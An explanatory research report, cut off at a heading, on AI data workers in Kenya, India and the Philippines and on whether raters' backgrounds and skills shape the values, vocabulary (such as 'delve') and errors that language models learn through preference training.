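Location is a more obvious barrier. Only 18% of the jobs that AITraining.jobs listed on December 5 were open worldwide, though some of the others may accept workers from India or the Philippines. The site's listing *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* is open to applicants from 16 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine, but not to those from Kenya, India or the Philippines.

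Some hiring restrictions follow from the expertise needed. A developer that wants advice on American civil rights law will usually need an American lawyer, but expertise in physics or programming isn't tied to a country in this way. Requiring a degree from a "prestigious" university may also exclude good candidates from universities the recruiter doesn't recognise.

The closest research on access comes from Latin America. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 data annotators and argues that platforms reserve better-paid tasks for people with credentials or corporate connections, leaving most women in poorly paid work. Clients also prefer European Spanish and can pay more than three times as much for recordings from Spain as for those from Latin America. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a data company, and the survey is too small to show how common these barriers are.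 Speakers of Kenyan, Indian or Philippine English could face a similar disadvantage, but nobody seems to have measured it.

*An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), based on ten interviews in China and Australia, reports that people with doctorates or equivalent qualifications in richer countries can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, though such tasks are rare. Workers on general tasks may receive A$6 a day or less, so an hour of specialist work at A$400 pays more than 66 days of general work. Workers in China can't use the American platforms, and those who try by using a VPN to hide their location risk losing their accounts.

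Companies have a financial reason to recruit specialists in poorer countries. A lawyer suing Mercor told Dzieza that if American data workers organised, companies could hire people elsewhere for less. Kenyan or Indian graduates might then get more of the specialist work without specialist pay. No study appears to have tracked how many data workers from the three countries move into these jobs, or what they earn there.

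### Specialists' work is being automated too

A man with a master's degree in linguistics had written rubrics steadily for a year when the models became much harder to stump in late 2025. They could find the right papers on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to about one, his colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza interviewed him. Here the models' progress removed the need for one kind of human data, even though no AI system had taken over rubric writing.

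Suppliers are preparing for methods that need fewer human judgments. In July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated software workplaces where a model can practise tasks and learn from whether it completes them. Some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback in certain situations, according to 茄子. People still have to design them, and Mercor's chief executive expects more knowledge workers to do so.

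All of Yang's interviewees said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and slower. Mercor's revenue grew quickly over the same period, and the platforms had almost 5,000 open roles in December. Total demand can grow while work in individual specialties disappears. When the linguist looked for another project, he found openings only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

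## Do raters' backgrounds change the values a model learns?

Raters' backgrounds can change the values a model learns, but most of the changes researchers have measured so far are small. Replacing raters changes what a model learns only where the new raters would choose differently from the old ones, and only if the answers they compare let them express that difference. No published experiment seems to have tested this by comparing outsourced raters in Kenya, India or the Philippines with the specialists developers now hire.

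### How the mix of raters changes the reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend a cousin a month's wages. A cautious answer suggests putting the terms in writing, and a warmer one encourages the user to help. In group A, 80% of raters prefer the cautious answer. In group B, only 40% do. The reward model learns from the support in the pool as a whole:

support = a × 80% + (1 − a) × 40%

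If group A supplies 70% of the comparisons, 68% of all comparisons favour the cautious answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75 points in favour of the cautious answer. If group A supplies only 20% of the comparisons, support for the cautious answer falls to 48% and the gap becomes −0.08, so the warmer answer scores higher even though no rater has changed their mind.

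| Share of comparisons from group A | Reward gap if the groups differ (80% and 40%) | Reward gap if they agree (80% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.75 | +1.39 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.39 |
| 20% | −0.08 | +1.39 |

The last column shows that the mix of raters doesn't matter where the groups agree. For example, both groups would probably prefer a chatbot that names the right president of South Africa.

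The shift in support equals the change in group A's share multiplied by the difference in support between the groups. In the example, a 50-point change in share and a 40-point difference between the groups move support by 20 points. If the groups differed by only 5 points, the same change in share would move support by 2.5 points, which could reverse the preference only on questions where raters were almost evenly split.

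Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose the two answers are the only options and start out equally likely. With the penalty setting β at 1, a model trained on the first pool gives the cautious answer 68% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time, and the view of nearly a third of the pool almost disappears. A model trained on the second pool, also with β at 0.1, gives the cautious answer only 31% of the time.

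These shares refer to comparisons, not people, so the most prolific raters count for more, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 pool.

### Training models on one group's feedback

The most direct test is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to judge five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The participants gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

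All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile, such as one asking why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

The researchers then estimated how ratings varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report, for example, that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. That figure refers to odds, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a higher toxicity rating, a comparable man would have a chance of about 45%. The last column of the table makes the same conversion for the other significant differences:

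| Groups compared | Quality rated | Difference in odds of a higher rating | A 50% chance would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Black with White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
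| Black with White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Both countries are rich and Western, so this is weak evidence that Americans and Kenyans would not differ either.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Raters gave the same answer different scores in about 85% of cases. On toxicity, chance-corrected agreement within the groups ranged from only 0.33 to 0.44. A rater's group is therefore a weak guide to any one judgment. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes similar evidence from Orlikowski and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict individual raters' judgments and found that demographic information did not improve its predictions.

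In the main experiment, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization to tune seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from one group at a time. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers.

Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, but each appeared in only one of the two traits. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

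The emotional-awareness results seem counterintuitive at first, because conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware. A likely explanation is that a group with a more generous standard approves answers that a stricter group would mark down, so its feedback does less to improve them.

But the final scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. If its standard is closer to that of White liberals, it will give higher scores to models trained on their feedback. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but they could have shared the same standard. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the groups' feedback produced different models than it does about which model was better.

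### Group differences beside other choices

The same study makes it possible to compare the effect of the raters with that of the methods for collecting and combining their ratings. The paper describes a five-point scale as 22% more effective than a two-point scale at reducing toxicity, and keeping every rating as 53% more effective than majority voting. Those are relative figures. Percentage points allow a fairer comparison with the difference between men's and women's feedback:

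| Change | Extra reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 4.4 points |
| Every rating kept instead of majority vote | 8.4 points |
| Every rating kept instead of unanimous ratings only | 20.3 points |

The choice of scale mattered only slightly more than the raters' gender, while the treatment of disagreement mattered much more. Some of the effect of how disagreement was treated may reflect the amount of data. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the answers.

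Data quantity is a weaker explanation for the poor result of majority voting, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and still reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating (22.9 points compared with 24.2). If two people rate an answer 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 1, a majority vote records 5 and discards the dissent. The average is 3.7, which the researchers rounded to 4, so it keeps some of the dissent.

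This experiment compared feedback from women only with feedback from men only, so a real change in a rater pool would usually have a smaller effect. If the effect is proportional to women's share of the ratings, raising that share from 50% to 70% would reduce toxicity by about 0.7 points. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and none of the raters were in Kenya, India or the Philippines. Their disagreements about gender may not resemble disagreements about religion, money or respect for elders.

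### Differences between countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the South African president example, covers many more places. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots and scored each answer from 1 to 100. They chose their own subjects, but the researchers asked them to include topics that mattered to them or divided their communities. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good.

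The models' popularity varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than in the full sample, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation was probably due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings.

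People in different regions also asked about different things. Americans, for instance, brought up abortion more often than participants anywhere else. This may explain some of the disagreement, since a model can be better on one subject than another, but it can't explain all of it. People still preferred different answers when their prompts were almost identical, such as when they asked whether God exists.

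Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group picked one model for everyone. People who weren't men tended to be less satisfied when 100 American men chose than when a representative group of 100 Americans did. A group of 100 White Americans produced slightly higher average satisfaction across the population than the representative group did, but lower satisfaction among people who weren't White. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when participants saw it alongside up to three others.

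In this simulation, people selected a finished model, which isn't the same as training one. It still shows how badly one group's preferences can serve another, which is the risk of training a model for everyone on feedback from a narrow pool of raters.

In a larger survey, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues questioned 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, in their own languages and chose among four answers. One was a chatbot's usual reply. The researchers prepared the other three so that two took opposite positions on a value and the third was balanced.

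Most of the questions used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study. One runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from "survival" values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which prioritise individual autonomy.

In all five countries, the typical participant was near the middle of both scales, and many people were in each of the four corners. Someone who prefers religious consolation to secular advice could easily be American or Indian. Moving work from one of these countries to another would therefore change the raters' values less than national stereotypes suggest, unless the supplier recruited people who were unrepresentative of the population. Outsourcing firms may do this, since their workers tend to be young and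 have university degrees.

### When all the answers are alike

Zhang and colleagues also put the requests to 21 chatbots. In English, every chatbot's answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the chatbots' range covered only 41% of the human participants' scores. Some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

This uniformity limits what any group of raters can teach a model. Some people who write to a chatbot about a bereavement would like it to mention their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. A rater who sees four secular answers can only pick the best secular one. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values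 raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a value from the usual kind of answers. They used an AI judge to simulate a pool of raters who all preferred, for example, the more traditional answer, and trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models expressed the value more strongly than the originals about half the time, roughly what would be expected by chance. That rose to 70% to 90% when the answers were deliberately varied.

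In the lending example, this would be like offering raters two cautious answers. Groups A and B might both prefer the one with clearer wording, and the mix of raters would then not affect how cautious the model became.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues found the same limitation in *Value Drifts* (2025) by following models through training. Earlier research mostly compared finished models' answers with opinion polls (such as Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), and later studies examined the diversity of values in models (such as Ryan and colleagues, 2024). Comparing a finished model with a poll can show whose opinions it resembles, but not when it acquired them. Bhatia and colleagues instead asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training and recorded whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

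Most of the change came early, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised its neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points, though neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

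The preference comparisons that followed generally had less effect. One of the two sets, Anthropic's largely American collection from 2022, left the models' positions on abortion nearly unchanged. The preferred and rejected answers in both sets usually expressed similar values and differed in length, tone or style, so the American raters' choices contained little information about their politics.

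But with the other set, UltraFeedback, one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization increased one model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another common method, which penalised changes from the earlier model more strictly, barely changed that support with the same data. The raters' values can therefore have a large effect, a small one or none, depending on the answers they see and how the developer uses their choices.

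These results suggest that the people who write example answers may shape a model's values more than the people who compare answers. Specialists now do much of this writing, so replacing generalists with them could matter more at this stage than in preference comparisons. But the example answers in the experiment came largely from AI systems. The results therefore show that the imitation stage has a strong effect, but they don't show how much a human writer's background changes the values a model learns.

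### Evidence from India, Kenya and the Philippines

Of the three countries, India has the most comparable data. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety judgments on 990 chatbot conversations from raters in India and the United States. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data, reports 173 raters, balanced by country and gender. Each conversation received about 70 judgments, compared with three to five in most annotation projects, so researchers can separate a difference between the countries from ordinary disagreement among individuals.

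Zhang and colleagues later released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 preference comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries as their survey. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the researchers deliberately varied the answers. The dataset is therefore much better suited to finding differences in values than the older American set. But its raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Even the lowest rate is more than ten times the average pay at Indian outsourcing firms in 2022, so the Indians in the dataset may not resemble outsourced workers.

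In *CuBEs* (2026), Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji recruited 60 people in 12 countries, including the Philippines, India, Nigeria and Uganda but not Kenya. Participants read short texts and decided whether an AI system had behaved badly, for example by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. Majorities in the Philippines, Pakistan and Nigeria said that scenarios invoking a stereotype showed implicit bias, while majorities in the other countries said "partially" or "no". The majorities in all 12 countries gave the same answer to only one of 11 questions.

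These differences are suggestive at best, because each country had only five raters. If people in both countries were evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, two panels of five would reach opposite majorities half the time. An AI system had also adapted the texts to each country. The Filipino version of one scenario concerned *usog*, a folk explanation for illness, so raters elsewhere judged a different story. Some of the apparent differences between raters may therefore come from the texts.

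In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities, including the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, judged how well AI-generated stories fitted their cultures. Within each Kenyan community, raters agreed moderately, at 0.60 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. AI judges' scores correlated more strongly with the Luo ratings (0.82 to 0.89) than with the Kikuyu ratings (0.50 to 0.64). A developer that recorded its raters only as "Kenyan" could miss differences like these.

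*The Ghost Annotator*, another 2026 study, offers an indirect check on the idea that African moderators passed their values on to AI systems. It compared language models' content moderation judgments with those of human annotators grouped by age, gender and region. On three of the four datasets used to profile the models, the models' judgments were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. On the fourth, the closest group varied by model.

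If young Kenyan moderators had strongly shaped what these models treat as offensive, the opposite pattern would be more likely. The observed pattern doesn't rule out a smaller influence, since the annotators came from a whole region and weren't necessarily data workers. Moderators at an outsourcing firm also apply a client's rules, which may differ from their own views.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India and Kenya, with roughly a third of them in the United States. They ranked four answers to each prompt, on subjects where values might differ. Their rankings matched those of a model applying OpenAI's written guidelines about 80% of the time, with more disagreement over political content, sexual material and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI published no breakdown of these results by country, so agreement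 could have been lower among Kenyans or Indians.

The participants also wrote criteria for good answers, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned into rubrics. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for avoiding moral or religious commentary, while others called for including the Islamic context or discussing the harm to women. The shortened rubric kept a criterion on gender equality but dropped the one on Islam.

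The researchers shortened rubrics by favouring highly rated criteria that didn't conflict, and they acknowledge that the result often reflects the dominant views in the pool. A pool with more West African Muslims might have kept different criteria. Because developers reuse rubrics, the makeup of a small group of writers could affect a lot of training.

Hitzig and colleagues also tested the rubrics on 297 new people from 31 countries. Both new and returning participants preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of comparisons. Criteria from one group therefore predicted another group's choices about as well as they predicted the original group's, though neither prediction was strong. The test covered just 140 prompts and did not compare individual countries.

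### How to measure the effect of hiring specialists

When a developer replaces outsourced generalists with specialists, the new raters may differ in profession, country, age and income. They may also do different work, such as writing rubrics instead of choosing between answers. If the model then became more cautious, outsiders could not tell which change caused this.

A better test would compare doctors and people without medical training in both Kenya and the United States. All four groups would judge the same answers, with the same instructions and comparable pay. Profession would be the likely cause if doctors in both countries chose alike and differed from everyone else, while country would be the better explanation if Kenyans differed from Americans whether or not they had medical training. The answers would need to vary in values as well as quality, or the test could miss real differences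 for the reason Zhang and colleagues identified.

It would also need many more raters than the five per country in *CuBEs*. Suppose 65% of specialists and 55% of generalists prefer a cautious answer. If each person made one judgment, researchers would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The researchers would then train copies of the same model on each group's feedback and on realistic mixtures, using the same number of comparisons each time. They would repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. People from all the groups should judge the trained models, because a single AI judge could favour one group's standards, as GPT-4o-mini may have done in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

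To apply the results to a real chatbot, researchers would still need to know how the developer's mix of raters had changed. If specialists with the preferences above went from supplying 20% of the comparisons to 80%, support for the cautious answer would rise from 57% to 63%, and its reward advantage from 0.28 to 0.53. The model would become more cautious, but the preferred answer would stay the same. Developers and their suppliers could work out these shares from their own records. Independent researchers can't, but they could compare the raters without a developer's help.

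## Did African and Asian raters teach chatbots to say "delve"?

There is little evidence that African or Asian raters taught chatbots to say "delve". Preference training may have encouraged such words, but no study has shown that raters in Africa or Asia like them more than raters elsewhere do. The main experiment had no participants from richer countries, and the researchers had removed "delve" from the texts.

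### Where the idea came from

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. Many Nigerians replied that the word was ordinary English to them, and some worried that professors would accuse foreign students of cheating, according to TheCable (2024).

About a week later, Alex Hern proposed an explanation in the Guardian. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that the workers who trained chatbots had passed on their own vocabulary. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, called this "a pretty solid theory".

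For Hern to be right, "delve" must be more common in the raters' English, those raters must have supplied a good share of the training material, and that material must have made models use the word more. Public records offer little evidence that the raters supplied that much of the material. The only African known to have worked on InstructGPT was Zimbabwean, and OpenAI's contract in Nairobi did not cover preference comparisons.

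### Is "delve" more common in Nigeria?

In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) searched a large collection of online news for "delve into". The phrase was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This ranking would fit a version of the hypothesis with Indian raters better than it fits Hern's version. But news differs from business English, and the collection includes articles written since ChatGPT's release. Overall use of the phrase nearly tripled in 2023, so the ranking may partly reflect where journalists use chatbots.

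Older collections avoid that problem but are too small. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) checked samples of English from around the world and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were unusually common. Most of the samples had about a million words. "Delve" appears only once or twice per million words on Wikipedia and in news text, so a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference.

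In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found "delve" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in American English. However, the Nigerian figure is based on only five word pairs containing "delve", which could come from as few as three uses.

### The first experiment: 201 people in India

Juzek and Ward first identified 21 words that had become much more common in medical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words by 2024.

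They then recruited 201 people in India through Prolific and showed them pairs of abstracts describing the same research. ChatGPT had written one version with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. In one pair, a study of spinal injuries either "delves into" or "explores" the effects of blood pressure. After exclusions, the researchers had 607 ratings of 30 pairs.

Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). In the half of the pairs where "delve" or a form of it appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the other half.

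This result doesn't refute Hern's hypothesis. By 2024 some participants probably recognized "delve" as a sign of AI writing, whereas the raters for the first version of ChatGPT had no reason to avoid it. Telling ChatGPT to include words such as "surpasses" also made some abstracts worse. For example, it ended the spinal-injury abstract with findings that "surpass previous knowledge".

### The second experiment: 400 people in the Global South

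In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after its further training. Both continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The exact multiple is unreliable because the earlier version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, but the later version used it more than 100 times.

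The further training included preference comparisons, imitation of example answers and safety training. Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most likely cause because nobody had linked the other stages to overused words. To test this, they had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, then paired abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. They discarded every abstract containing "delve" or another of the 21 best-known "AI words" to avoid the problem they had in India.

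The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, about 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. They excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

The paper describes this preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but the test behind that figure treats every rating as independent. Each remaining participant rated about 19 pairs, and people can have consistent tastes. The paper also reports a regression that allows for this, which estimates the preference at 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The reported significance test compares that estimate with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected if participants had no preference. The estimate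 is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.13), so the result could plausibly be chance.

Participants seemed to dislike "nuanced", the word that increased most in Llama. They chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, or something other than raters' preferences may have made Llama use it.

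### How a small preference could grow

If the preference is real, reinforcement learning could exaggerate it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096 points. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred version by exp(0.096/β), where β is the penalty setting.

Suppose a model would originally write the version with the favoured words 10% of the time:

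| β | Odds multiplied by | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |

This is an illustration, not a measurement of Llama. It assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly, that the two versions differ in no other way that raters care about, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum.

Any error in the estimate grows too. The regression is compatible with a preference of about 49% to 55%, which, with β at 0.1, would mean anything from a modest fall in the odds to a ninefold rise.

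### Would raters elsewhere have chosen differently?

The 2025 experiment can't show that the preference is regional because it had no comparison group from richer countries. If Americans also chose the favoured words 52.4% of the time, replacing African raters with American ones would not change this part of the reward. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they cannot tell whether age, location, dialect or the task itself explains the choices.

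The rating task itself is a plausible cause, because raters who have to judge an unfamiliar text quickly may take learned-sounding words as a sign of quality, wherever they live. The experiment may have understated this effect because it excluded people who rushed or missed the attention checks, some of whom may have behaved more like raters working against a time limit.

Age could also matter. Data workers tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young raters in any country might have favoured them.

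Raters also don't necessarily want a chatbot to write the way they do. For *DialectLLM* (2026), speakers of six kinds of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Philippine, compared two versions of an assistant's answers in their dialect. They preferred the version designed for an assistant 81% of the time, and commented that some features of the other version were natural for a user but unsuitable for a chatbot. One participant from India praised the assistant version for avoiding filler words. This weakens the assumption that raters reward whatever is common in their own speech, though they could still favor formal words like "delve".

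Chatbots also don't write African English in general. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models lean towards American usage by default, and often still do when asked for British English. A few words could still have come from elsewhere.

### Explanations that don't depend on raters' choices

Some overused words may come from the example answers used in imitation training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh also tested published versions of several models from successive stages of training to find out where such habits begin. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, never chose "serendipity" before imitation training but chose it 14% of the time afterwards. Preference training cut this to 7%, and the final reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

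This result covers one word in one model, and two smaller models never chose that word at any stage. But it shows that imitation can introduce a favourite word and preference training can reduce its use, which makes it harder to attribute all of Llama's change to preferences. The result doesn't rule out an influence from African workers, because Hern also had in mind the examples they wrote.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) casts more doubt on the role of later training. It compared four models before and after that training and found no statistically significant difference in how far their style departed from ordinary writing. It proposes instead that people mostly use chatbots in ways that call for formal explanation, which brings out formal language the models had already learned. Its measure combines many features of style and could miss a large change in a few words,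 so this result doesn't directly contradict the increase in "nuanced".

"Rather than" is another of AI's verbal habits. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that the phrase was about seven times as common in language-technology papers in 2026 as in 2019. In open preference datasets, which included judgments by both people and AI systems, raters favoured answers containing it. AI judges share this preference, so a regional dialect isn't needed to explain it, although they could have learned it from earlier human raters.

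But a preference for a phrase does not always lead to the amplification in the table above. In Tülu 3, an open model whose training stages are public, "rather than" was no more common after preference training than before it.

Evidence from other languages is harder to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that the words OpenAI's GPT-4.1 overuses have similar meanings across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that these words include a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. Nigerian business English is unlikely to be a direct source of Korean vocabulary, but a preference learned in English could carry over into other languages.

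### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

The most direct newer test uses Remotasks' withdrawal from Nigeria in March 2024. Chooi reasoned that Nigerian raters had probably worked on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, but not on Llama 3.1, released a year later. He compared each model's word pairs with samples of Nigerian and American English. On the scale below, 0 means identical frequencies and 1 means no word pairs in common:

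| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before further training | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 after | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 before further training | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 after | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both moved away from Nigerian and American English, but Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian sample than from the American one. On this relative measure, the paper concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moved away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which Chooi connects with the formality of Nigerian English.

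Those small differences have several possible causes. The Nigerian and American samples contain different kinds of writing, and Meta changed much more than its raters between the two models. The claim that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 is also only an inference from Meta's probable use of Scale AI, Remotasks' parent company.

After further training, Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, used "delve" in 12 word pairs, compared with 7 for Llama 2 in a sample of similar size. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that Nigerian raters taught the models the word, but Chooi rightly considers the numbers too small for a conclusion.

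### What would settle the question

Chooi suggests giving identical models the same example answers and then training each on feedback from a different English-speaking population. Raters in Nigeria, Kenya, India, the Philippines, Britain and the United States could judge the same pairs of answers, differing only in whether they say "delve" or "examine". Giving half the raters in each country a tight time limit would help separate the effect of dialect from that of haste, and comparing raters of the same age would rule out age as an explanation. The researchers would then count how often each model used "delve" on new prompts.

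Such a study would have to be large. If one group chose "delve" 52.4% of the time and another 50%, researchers would need about 6,800 independent judgments from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person judged many pairs. They would also have to account for people associating "delve" with AI, perhaps by testing equally formal words that don't yet have that association.

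Even a clear result would show only that raters can teach a model their vocabulary. To find out whether Nigerians taught ChatGPT to say "delve", OpenAI would have to check its records from before the word became notorious, to see where its raters lived, who wrote the example answers, and whether raters in some countries chose answers containing "delve" more often than others. Outsiders can partly check the regional explanation using the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. If the mostly American raters who made them also favoured such words, that explanation would be less likely.

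## Do skill and working conditions change the errors a model learns?

Skill and working conditions change which mistakes raters make, and collecting more judgments does not keep all of those mistakes out of the reward model. Specialists catch some errors that other people miss, but they also overlook some and disagree with each other. No published experiment seems to have trained identical models on feedback from specialists and non-specialists and compared the models' errors.

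### Random error, shared error and the size of the pool

Suppose raters choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. On average, all possible raters would pick the gentle one 50% of the time, but one rater might pick it 35% of the time and another 65%. If these individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average rate in a randomly recruited pool will typically differ from 50% by 15 points divided by the square root of the number of raters. One-off slips, such as clicking the wrong button, add a separate error that depends on the total number of labels.

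| Raters | Labels from each | Error from raters' leanings | Error from one-off slips (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 0.034 | 0.0005 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 20 people makes the error from slips negligible, but the result still reflects those people's leanings. If the workload is uneven and half of them supply 80% of the labels, the error from leanings rises to 0.039, about the same as with 15 raters who share the work equally.

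An error of 0.034 would turn an even split into 53.4% support for the gentle answer, a reward gap of 0.14 points. With the penalty setting β at 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of that answer by 3.9, compared with 1.2 for the 1,000-person pool's error. A developer that replaces 1,000 generalists with 20 specialists could therefore get better individual judgments but a less representative pool.

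Adding raters doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If everyone picks the gentle answer 5 percentage points too often, the average is off by 5 points whether there are 20 raters or 1,000.

Random guesses can also distort what a model learns. Suppose careful raters would choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time, and a polished answer over a plain one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would give accuracy 1.39 points and polish 0.85. If half the raters can't check the facts and guess, the accurate answer is chosen 65% of the time, and accuracy earns 0.62 points. Those raters can still recognise polish, so its value stays the same. If the two effects add up, a polished wrong answer now scores 0.23 points higher than a plain correct one.

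### Why wrong answers can win

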